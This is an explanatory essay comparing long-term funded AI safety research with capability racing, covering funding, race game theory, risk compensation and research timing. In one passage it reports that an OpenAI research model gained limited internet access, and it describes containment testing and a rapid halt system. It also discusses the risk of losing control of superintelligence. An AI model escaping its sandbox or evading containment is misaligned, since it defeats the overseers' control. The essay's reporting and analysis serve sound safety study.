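# Long-term funded AI research programmes as an alternative to racing for capability

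## What long-term AI research programmes are and what they compete with

Long-term AI research programmes study artificial intelligence, especially its safety, with funding and a mission that stay stable for years. Their supporters usually contrast them with the current race, in which a few rich companies and the governments behind them each try to be first to build the most powerful systems. Some think long-term research should come before any more capable systems are built, while others only want it to keep pace with their development.

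A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Capability racing happens when developers or states hurry to build more capable AI because they fear a rival will get there first. A company that builds data centres because customers have already ordered the capacity is meeting demand, not racing, though the two can look the same from outside.

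There is decent evidence that the fear is real. *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria as saying of the four largest American builders of data centres that "none of them is willing to lose." Governments talk in a similar way. President Trump has called for unchallenged American dominance in AI, and President Macron has described France's AI investment as a fight for sovereignty, according to *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026) by Scott Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Wallsten also recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a flat commitment not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure as one reason.

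### The research

Safety research is research meant to prevent serious harm from AI. It includes alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). People also use the term more loosely. Wallsten counts at least four things they call "AI safety": alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, the engineering of reliable products, and the design of institutions to govern AI development. An alignment theorist and a corporate ethics team can both work on "safety" and share almost no expertise.

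This looseness makes funding hard to count. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, pledged $25 billion across health and "AI resilience". The resilience part covers model safety, but also safer tools for young users and preparedness for biological threats, including natural ones, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It is unclear how much of the $25 billion will pay for alignment.

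Foundational research aims to explain how AI systems work in general, with no product due. It overlaps with safety research. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit with founders from cryptography and other fields, does work that is both. Its researchers want exact definitions of "safe", mechanisms with guarantees they can analyse before anyone deploys a system, and proofs that some goals are impossible under given assumptions. Checking whether a finished chatbot will explain how to make a poison is safety research but not foundational. A theory of why large neural networks learn as well as they do would be foundational, and might help someone build a stronger model as much as a safer one.

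### Ways to pay for it

A long-horizon programme, in the strict sense, has secured funding and a stable mission for about five years or more. Whether an effort qualifies depends a good deal on the form its funding takes.

A project grant pays for a stated piece of work, with set deliverables and a short term. The UK government's AI Security Institute created a fund, the Alignment Project, that works this way. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first 60 awards, from a pot of £27 million. A single project typically gets between £50,000 and £1 million (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*), which is enough for a small team with a definite question.

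Block funding lets an institution or person decide what research to spend it on. Some recent grants from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, come close to this. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, to expand its work, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes both grants as support for an organisation's growth and does not list specific experiments. Neither grant lasts five years, so even generous institutional funding can be too short to count as long-term.

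An endowment is capital that its owner invests so that the yearly return pays for the work. Wallsten proposes one for an institute of about fourteen resident scholars who would spend a decade or more building the concepts that AI governance lacks, much as the RAND Corporation did for nuclear strategy over some fifteen years. The endowment would be irrevocable, so that the donor could not use future funding to influence the findings. He puts the budget at about $12 million a year. If the institute drew 4% of its capital annually, it would need $12 million ÷ 0.04 = $300 million up front. The drawback is that a donor has to give 25 years' worth of budget before the institute publishes any research.

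### Three things "alternative to racing" can mean

People who call a research programme an alternative to racing may mean a substitute, a counterweight or a reallocation. These require very different things, and an argument against one often does not apply to the others.

**A substitute** is a single programme that replaces the competing developers. Most proposals for an international AI project are of this kind, and would allow training above some threshold of compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models) only inside the project. This is very hard to achieve, because every developer able to train a frontier model has to join or stop, someone has to be able to catch those who cheat, and the project then has to use the time it gains for safety. If one capable state stays out, the project becomes another competitor in the race.

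Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* gives some reason to think enforcement is possible. Training runs above a high threshold are so expensive that only a handful of actors could attempt them, and supervisors from the project could work inside those few companies. Because this argument depends on high costs, it is stronger for the next frontier model than for copies and adaptations of the last one. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people can run and modify it cheaply.

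**A counterweight** is an independent programme that runs beside the developers and leaves them free to carry on. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it hopes to put rigorous alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing" with the frontier companies. LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is another counterweight. It chose nonprofit status to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

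A long-term research programme is much easier to start than an effort to halt the race, because it does not require anybody to stop. To offset the race, it has to produce methods that work on models other people built, before those people need them. Even a programme that does superb science could fail if developers do not adopt its methods.

A long-term research programme also has to avoid becoming a competitor, and the distinction is not always clear. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) describes 29 young companies that together raised $23 billion over two years, many to pursue long-term research with little to sell. One of them, Safe Superintelligence Inc., has raised a reported $8 billion and intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Its funding is long-term, but it is still another company developing advanced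 AI. LawZero is also closer to being a competitor than its legal form suggests. Its funding announcement (LawZero, 2026) describes its goal as a new form of "advanced, safe and capable AI" and quotes Canadian and German ministers praising the project for strengthening their countries' technological sovereignty, which is also how states justify racing.

**A reallocation** happens when the developers or states themselves move money from capability to safety. It needs no new institution. Safety's share of total spending must go up, and that share can fall even while the safety budget grows. A developer that spends $1 on safety for every $9 on capability has a safety share of 10%. If it doubles its safety spending and triples its capability spending, safety gets $2 out of $29, or about 7%.

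By that test, most of the corporate safety money of 2026 is hard to classify. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, promised British safety researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources*. The commitment is long-term and useful, but it doesn't require Nvidia to sell fewer chips to developers. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a 26% stake in OpenAI, worth around $130 billion in March 2026 according to Observer, so the foundation has more to give if the company does well in the race. Its grants may do a great deal of good, but they redirect some of the proceeds of racing more than they reduce the racing itself.

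Shifting funding to long-term research can reduce racing only if a developer holds back some capability spending and enough of its rivals do the same that it doesn't fall behind.

### Differential development

All three draw on an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development. His paper on threats to humanity's survival, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Applied to AI, this means speeding up protective or helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones.

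The relative timing of protective methods and dangerous capabilities matters most. If a protective method is ready at date *P* and the dangerous capability it guards against arrives at date *D*, the margin *D* − *P* should be above zero and preferably large. A substitute mostly aims to delay *D*, a counterweight aims to bring *P* forward while taking *D* as given, and a reallocation does some of each. A research programme can therefore succeed by this measure without slowing any developer.

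A programme can also fail in these terms while doing excellent safety research. An alignment technique that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more valuable, which may attract investment and speed up the next model. If a discovery brings *P* forward by one year and *D* forward by two, the margin shrinks by a year. People disagree about how often this happens, and the answer probably differs a lot between, say, a proof that some safety goal is impossible and a better way to train assistants.

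Forethought applies the idea within AI, separating capabilities to limit, permit and encourage. It would limit the ability to automate AI research, which could make all further progress very fast. It would permit cancer screening, and encourage forecasting, policy analysis and help with negotiating treaties, since these would help governments cope with other developments. A state could encourage such capabilities with grants, prizes or a promise to buy a system that reaches a set standard. On this view, a substitute that takes over all frontier training is too blunt, because it would hold back helpful systems along with dangerous ones. Forethought acknowledges that someone might train a permitted model further until it has a forbidden ability. This problem is worse with general-purpose models, because programming skill is useful for both a forecasting tool and AI research.

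### The difference in scale

To show what long-term AI research programmes compete with, people usually compare the programmes' budgets with the largest technology companies' capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on these in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*.

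*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans add up to as much as $740 billion. (The article's headline total of $828 billion includes SpaceX, which the 2025 figure leaves out.) *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a range of $720–740 billion for the same four companies, roughly 75–80% more than in 2025.

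Resolution's $160 million grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety, and $52 million of it depends on hiring and compute needs. LawZero's public funding is larger, at up to C$300 million, or about US$210 million at an exchange rate of 0.70.

| Safety money | Amount | Capital spending in 2025, as a multiple | Capital spending planned for 2026, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
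| Resolution's grant, in full | $160 million | about 2,600 | 4,500–4,600 |
| LawZero's public funding, at its maximum | about $210 million | about 2,000 | 3,400–3,500 |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety and security commitments in the same year | $351 million (2025); over $1 billion expected (2026) | about 1,200 | under 740 |

At the 2026 rate, the four companies spend as much as Resolution's entire grant about every two hours. The last row is the fairest of the three because it compares one year of giving with one year of capital spending. It is also the only row in which the gap narrows, since Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled while capital spending rose by less than 80%.

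But none of these ratios compares safety research with capability research. Only about three-quarters of the big cloud companies' capital spending goes to AI infrastructure, according to an estimate in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025), and the rest pays for ordinary cloud services. Applying that share to the 2026 plans reduces Resolution's multiple to about 3,400. Much of the AI infrastructure is also used to serve paying customers, not to train models. Google's cloud business alone had a backlog of $460 billion in signed contracts in the spring, and OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves customers of the companies that build the data centres, as the finance professor Jessica Wachter points out in Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*. Some of the increase in spending is inflation. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft attributed $25 billion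 of its 2026 budget, as it stood in the spring, to higher prices for memory chips and components, an amount more than 150 times Resolution's grant.

Other errors make the capability figure too low. Capital spending excludes researchers' salaries, a large part of the cost of capability research, and a four-company total excludes every Chinese developer. The safety column is also incomplete, because frontier developers employ their own safety researchers.

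Still, even if only 1% of the 2026 capital spending went to capability research, that would be about $7.4 billion, some 46 times Resolution's grant and around seven times everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and security in the year. No counterweight could match the developers' computing power with these sums, and Resolution is not trying to. It plans no large training runs and will spend the money on researchers, AI models that help with theoretical work, and small and medium-sized experiments. It would take much less money to keep pace with a developer's alignment team than with its data centres.

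## How racing reduces safety, and the case for racing anyway

Making an AI system safer takes money, and it can also reduce the developer's speed or the system's performance. Testing takes weeks, a cautious design may perform worse, and a researcher who studies how the last model fails is not improving the next one. A developer with no rivals can accept this and finish a bit later, but in a race the lost speed or performance can decide who wins. How careful a developer is therefore depends partly on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them.

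Most formal work on how racing reduces safety starts from a short game theory paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It models the level of precaution competing teams would settle on if being first mattered a great deal.

### The basic model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

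A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success.

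At the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choices. Suppose there are two teams and each knows both teams' capabilities. The more capable team always wins, because it can lower its safety level to match its rival's and still be ahead. If its lead in capability is Δ, it sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The leader can't be more careful because the laggard would then race. If the leader chose 0.5, for example, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. When the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard has to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4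 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by racing.

Both teams would do better if the leader could take full precautions. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the laggard can't credibly promise to hold back once the leader has slowed down.

The paper also has formulas for the overall chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. With µ = 1, they give these figures:

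| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and extra teams usually do too, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Extra teams lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high µ). In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

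In the model from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge only slightly improves its odds with each corner it cuts, while a team that knows a rival is right behind it may be certain to lose unless it cuts corners. *Racing to the Precipice* described AI research as close to this state of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is much less true now that developers publish test scores with every release. This result has also held up least well. In a later model, summarised in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

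The model assumes one race with one winner and one moment of danger, whereas real developers release a new system every few months and can learn from small failures. It also assumes that all the teams agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real developers disagree about this. The 60% figure is therefore not a forecast, but the model is useful for showing how safety relates to the size of the lead and to enmity between teams.

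### What cheaper safety would change

In the paper, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Much of the case for long-term safety research is that it could reduce this loss. We can add this to the model by letting the score be *c* − *ks*, where *k* is 1 today and falls as research reduces the loss. The same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). If research halves the loss, so that *k* = 0.5, the level in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%, even though the teams are just as hostile and the lead is no bigger.

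This assumes that both teams get the cheaper method. If only the leader has it, the leader can maintain full safety. If only the laggard has it, racing becomes more attractive to the laggard, and the leader has to lower its safety level to about 0.27, which is worse than if nobody had discovered the method. When nobody knows who will be ahead, giving the method to one team at random results in an average safety level of about 0.63, compared with 0.8 if it is published. This modestly supports open safety research, but the result depends on the numbers in the example.

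A research programme that enters the race can reduce safety by narrowing the lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its rival 0.7, and a government funds a third team that reaches 0.8. The leader's margin halves to 0.1, and its safety level drops from 0.4 to 0.2. If the new team also halves the capability that everyone must give up to reach a given level of safety, the leader's safety level returns to 0.4, so the team's research has only offset the effect of its entry.

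The newcomer doesn't reduce safety if it doesn't mind losing. With an enmity of 0.1, it would stay out of the race even if the leader took full precautions, and the leader would have to worry only about its old rival. But the leader has to believe that the newcomer doesn't mind losing, which is harder when the programme's government backers talk about technological sovereignty, as LawZero's do.

### When developers spend the gain on speed

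The leader in this example gives up 0.4 of its score for safety both before and after the breakthrough, so the whole improvement goes into safety. A real developer might take some of it as extra performance. If it gave up only 0.3, its safety level would be 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If it gave up 0.2, the level would be back at 0.4 and the research would have improved only performance. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because they are wearing a seat belt.

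*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that making a risky technology safer can make disaster more likely. In its model, two states gradually learn about the technology. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. In one case, enmity is set at 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 18% to 16% can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, because a laggard that was waiting at 18% would deploy its most powerful version at 16%.

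Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive version of a related model, says that safety improvements from alignment research are highly unlikely to raise overall risk in practice. That would require an improvement that works equally well at every level of performance, and a particular rule for who wins the race. It is much more plausible that part of the safety benefit would be lost. Large improvements still help, and so do improvements for developers that are already pushing performance as far as they can, since they cannot go any faster. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that when enmity between states is high, even a fairly small safety improvement tends to reduce the overall risk, because the states were already taking most of the risks available to them.

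Jensen and colleagues' own model examines cheaper compute rather than cheaper safety. In the model, developers buy compute and split it between performance and safety, and a parameter θ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more powerful. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them. A developer that quadruples the compute for both then doubles its performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 40% if θ is 0.5 and fall by about 30% if θ is 1.5. The odds don't change if θ is 1, and nobody knows whether θ is above or below 1 for real AI systems.

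Jensen and colleagues also ask which developers to subsidise, and their results are awkward for governments that want a responsible national champion. A big enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A small subsidy can reduce safety. Helping a developer that thinks safety is much harder than its competitors do is typically good, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often reduces safety, because its rivals respond by cutting corners. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. They also point out that the problem doesn't arise for an organisation that cares only about safety, which is a reason for a research programme not to sell products.

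### War and loss of control

In all these models, a race can lead to only one kind of disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an American race with China would carry three separate dangers: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI.

Racing could lead to war in several ways. Military AI shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground may be tempted to automate even nuclear decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides may believe they would win. And states have fought preventive wars before when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. It is uncertain whether AI would provoke such a war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as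 science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over what looks like harmless research. That would be easier to imagine if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

The fear of losing also raises enmity, which is the worst thing that can happen in the basic model. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Accepting such a risk corresponds to an enmity close to or even above 1. At *e* = 1, a leader with a margin of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

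Some people doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. AI development lacks the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, China's public behaviour doesn't look like a sprint, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports. If they are right, American talk of a race could start one. Their view is hard to verify from outside, because a secret programme would look much like no programme.

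### What two developers did in 2026

The models predict that a developer with close rivals will drop expensive precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risk, is the obvious test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, in September 2023, included a promise to stop development and deployment without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise, but the company dropped it in February 2026, partly under competitive pressure.

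In its place, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for external review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Dropping the promise fits the basic model well. A developer that promises to stop at a threshold whatever its rivals do is choosing full safety regardless of its lead, and one with a small lead over determined rivals can't do that and still win. But this doesn't prove that the race caused the change. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a response to more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and a company with no rivals might also have found the old thresholds unworkable. The weaker promise also doesn't show that the models became less safe. It is clearly less useful to others, though, because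 a rival or government deciding whether to hold back can no longer count on Anthropic to stop first. The company revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

OpenAI's conduct in the autumn suggests that a company can slow down for safety even while racing. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It also says that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. In August, the company had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward),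 according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

So a developer can stop in the middle of a race without waiting for its rivals. But the pause was short, even compared with the likely lead. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months and adds that it is unclear who is ahead. If the lead is three months, eleven days is about 12% of it. OpenAI was also reacting to something that had already happened in its systems and could have embarrassed or harmed the company directly, whereas Anthropic's old commitment concerned a future danger that the whole world would share. Competition may well erode precautions against shared future dangers first, but two companies are too few to tell.

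### The cost of delay

The simplest argument for speed is that people die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now beats never launching when

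(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Never launching is an extreme alternative, so he also lets the risk fall each year as safety research advances. Waiting then has a price, since people go on dying, and a benefit, since the eventual launch is safer. His formula for the best moment gives these results:

| | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
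|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best wait if the risk is 20% today | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Best wait if the risk is 50% today | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Risk that remains at launch | 20% or 50% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Better safety research can justify a longer wait before launch. If a long-horizon programme raised the yearly improvement in safety from 1% to 10%, a world facing a 50% risk should go from launching immediately to waiting more than nine years, because each year of delay would now reduce the risk enough to justify it. Discounting future years of life at 3% a year lengthens the waits, while giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have the most to gain from an early launch, shortens them.

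Most readers will balk at the bottom row, where research improves at 10% a year and the best time to launch is when there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that the calculation counts only people who are alive now, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only existing people and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

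Even on its own terms, Bostrom's argument counts against long delays but doesn't support racing. A research programme that runs alongside the race as a counterweight wouldn't delay anyone's cure. The objection that people would die waiting applies only to a programme that replaces racing, and such a programme could meet it by moving fairly fast.

Bostrom's more detailed model is less favourable to racing than his headline result. He expects safety to improve fastest just after a sufficiently powerful system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly towards that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He most favours a pause in which the front-runner uses up its own lead, since this requires no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But if racing has left the front-runner only a few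 months ahead, it can pause only briefly before losing its lead, at the point when a pause would be most valuable.

He also lists ways an imposed pause could backfire. Work might move to less cooperative states or into secret military projects, or better chips might accumulate so that progress jumps when the pause ends. These are serious problems for a moratorium, but they don't apply to funding more research.

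### If a less careful rival wins

Many people who dislike the race still think a responsible developer or country has to take part. They argue that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be whoever will take the most care. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could later use part of its lead to work on safety.

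The basic model partly supports this. If the leader in the example extends its margin from 0.2 to 0.3, its safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Jensen and colleagues' result about very large subsidies works the same way. But both depend on the rival failing to keep up. If the rival speeds up in response, the margin returns to 0.2 and the safety level to 0.4, while dangerous systems arrive sooner and research has less time to make safety easier to achieve.

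Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then either accept an American safety regime or lose a confrontation over it without inflicting more harm than Americans could bear. The United States might also lose its lead through espionage. They see little sign that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They add that it matters very little who wins if the winner's AI escapes control.

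The worry about a careless winner can also support sharing safety research. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, just as neither superpower gained from accidents with the other's nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An alignment method is harder to share safely if it also makes systems more capable. Unlike racing, publishing a method that doesn't add capability makes a victory by the less careful side less dangerous.

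Some scholars go further and argue that faster development could make the world more stable. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND. In the same collection, the policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster. Rendall and colleagues accept that more capable AI might help monitor arms control agreements and reduce the misperceptions that lead to war. But the AI would have to be built, and both sides would have to trust it, before the race to build it caused a crisis, and it is not obvious why hurrying would make them trust it.

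### Competition as redundancy

Competition also means the world does not depend on one organisation's judgement. If one developer picks a bad approach to alignment, others may have picked a better one. A monopoly could also stop developing AI permanently. Bostrom worries that a tightly enforced international ban would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, and that a dominant body might keep finding reasons to postpone a launch that had become worth the risk.

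This redundancy makes it more likely that someone solves a given safety problem, but also more likely that someone causes a disaster. If five independent research teams each have a 20% chance of solving some alignment problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and everybody can use the solution. But if five developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding a worldwide disaster, all five have to avoid it, because a single failure would affect everyone. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, compared with 95% for a single developer.

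It would probably be safer to have many research groups but few developers of the most dangerous systems. A race does roughly the opposite, because it increases the number of developers and gives them reasons to keep their research secret. But a sole developer would need outsiders who could check its work and overrule it. Without them, a 95% chance of safety would be a very optimistic estimate.

### Institutions first

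All of these arguments rest on the assumption that AI's effects on the world depend largely on how soon it becomes more capable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They therefore urge institutional reform, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

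If hospitals, armies and ministries need years to make use of a new AI system, a lead of a few months means little, and winning the race is worth less than the racers think. A smaller prize would lower enmity between them, and with it the pressure to cut corners. Slow adoption would also weaken Bostrom's case for haste, because a new system would at first save lives far more slowly than he assumes.

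A lot depends on whether AI can take over AI research. An AI laboratory can adopt a new model much faster than a hospital can, so progress inside laboratories might outpace any reform outside them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take this prospect seriously but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Alignment research includes plenty of open-ended work.

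Resilience measures such as stronger hospitals and better-defended computer networks reduce the damage from misuse and accidents, whoever causes them, and don't need any developer's cooperation. They would help much less against a superintelligence that its makers could not control. People who think that danger is remote can reasonably prioritise strengthening institutions, but those who think it is close will want alignment research to have started years ago.

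## Whether long research can finish in time

A funder who starts late can recover some of the lost time by hiring more people. How much depends on how much of the research is serial, meaning that each step must wait for the one before it. More people cannot shorten serial work, since nobody can test a theory before someone has thought of it. Other work is easy to divide. For example, a hundred researchers can look for faults in a hundred parts of a model at once.

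### Why extra researchers help less and less

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with several processors, and the formula that now bears his name works for teams of researchers too. Suppose one team would need *T* years for a whole programme, a share *s* of the work is serial, and *n* equally good teams split the rest. Then

time = *T*(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If a programme would take one team 20 years and 40% of the work is serial, ten teams would need 20 × (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 9.2 years. Adding a second team saves six years, but going from ten teams to twenty saves only about seven months, and no number of teams can finish in less than 8 years.

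The answer depends heavily on *s*, the serial share of the work, which nobody has measured for alignment. Ten teams would need 3.8 years if *s* were 10%, and 16.4 years if it were 80%. The formula leaves out the time teams lose coordinating with each other, so it underestimates how long big programmes would take. It also leaves out the chance that a line of research fails, which is a good reason to pay for several teams even when they save little time.

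Some alignment theorists think *s* is large. Many people can share the work of observing how current models behave, they say, but finding the right concepts is harder to divide. Mathematicians and physicists have sometimes worked for a generation with a slightly wrong idea before younger colleagues recognised the mistake. These theorists therefore object to research that advances alignment and capability together, even when alignment seems to gain more. If dangerous AI is nine years away and the serial work takes eight, a discovery that brings the danger forward by two years leaves too little time to finish, however many researcher-years of other safety work it saves.

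This argument depends on an accurate guess about *s*. Engineers can often work in parallel once somebody has the right framework, and technology has developed very fast in wartime. It is also hard to know in advance which steps are serial, since a small experiment sometimes shows that a long stretch of theoretical work was unnecessary.

The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure that serial work matters so much. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he asks when people should work on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He agrees that a long chain of deep research is a reason to start early, but it is the factor he is least certain of, and the examples he knew from business spanned a couple of years at most.

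Ord worried more about nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or work hard at something that later tools will make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Work that attracted people and money, or improved the field's direction, could be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract other scientists.

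Ord's advice assumed a wait of 25 to 35 years, because the survey he used gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. It is now much easier to tell which work will help, because researchers can study systems that actually misbehave. By Ord's own reasoning, someone who expects superintelligence in three years should already have moved from building the field to doing the research, while someone who expects it around 2050 faces about the same wait as he did.

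### Adding a deadline

Suppose dangerous AI arrives at a constant yearly rate *h*. At *h* = 0.1 the average wait is ten years, and at *h* = 0.3 it is a little over three. The chance that a programme lasting *t* years finishes first is exp(−*ht*). For the programme above, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Years needed | *h* = 0.05 | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 37% | 14% | 0.2% |
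| 2 | 14 | 50% | 25% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 63% | 40% | 6% |
| 20 | 8.6 | 65% | 42% | 8% |
| No limit | 8 | 67% | 45% | 9% |

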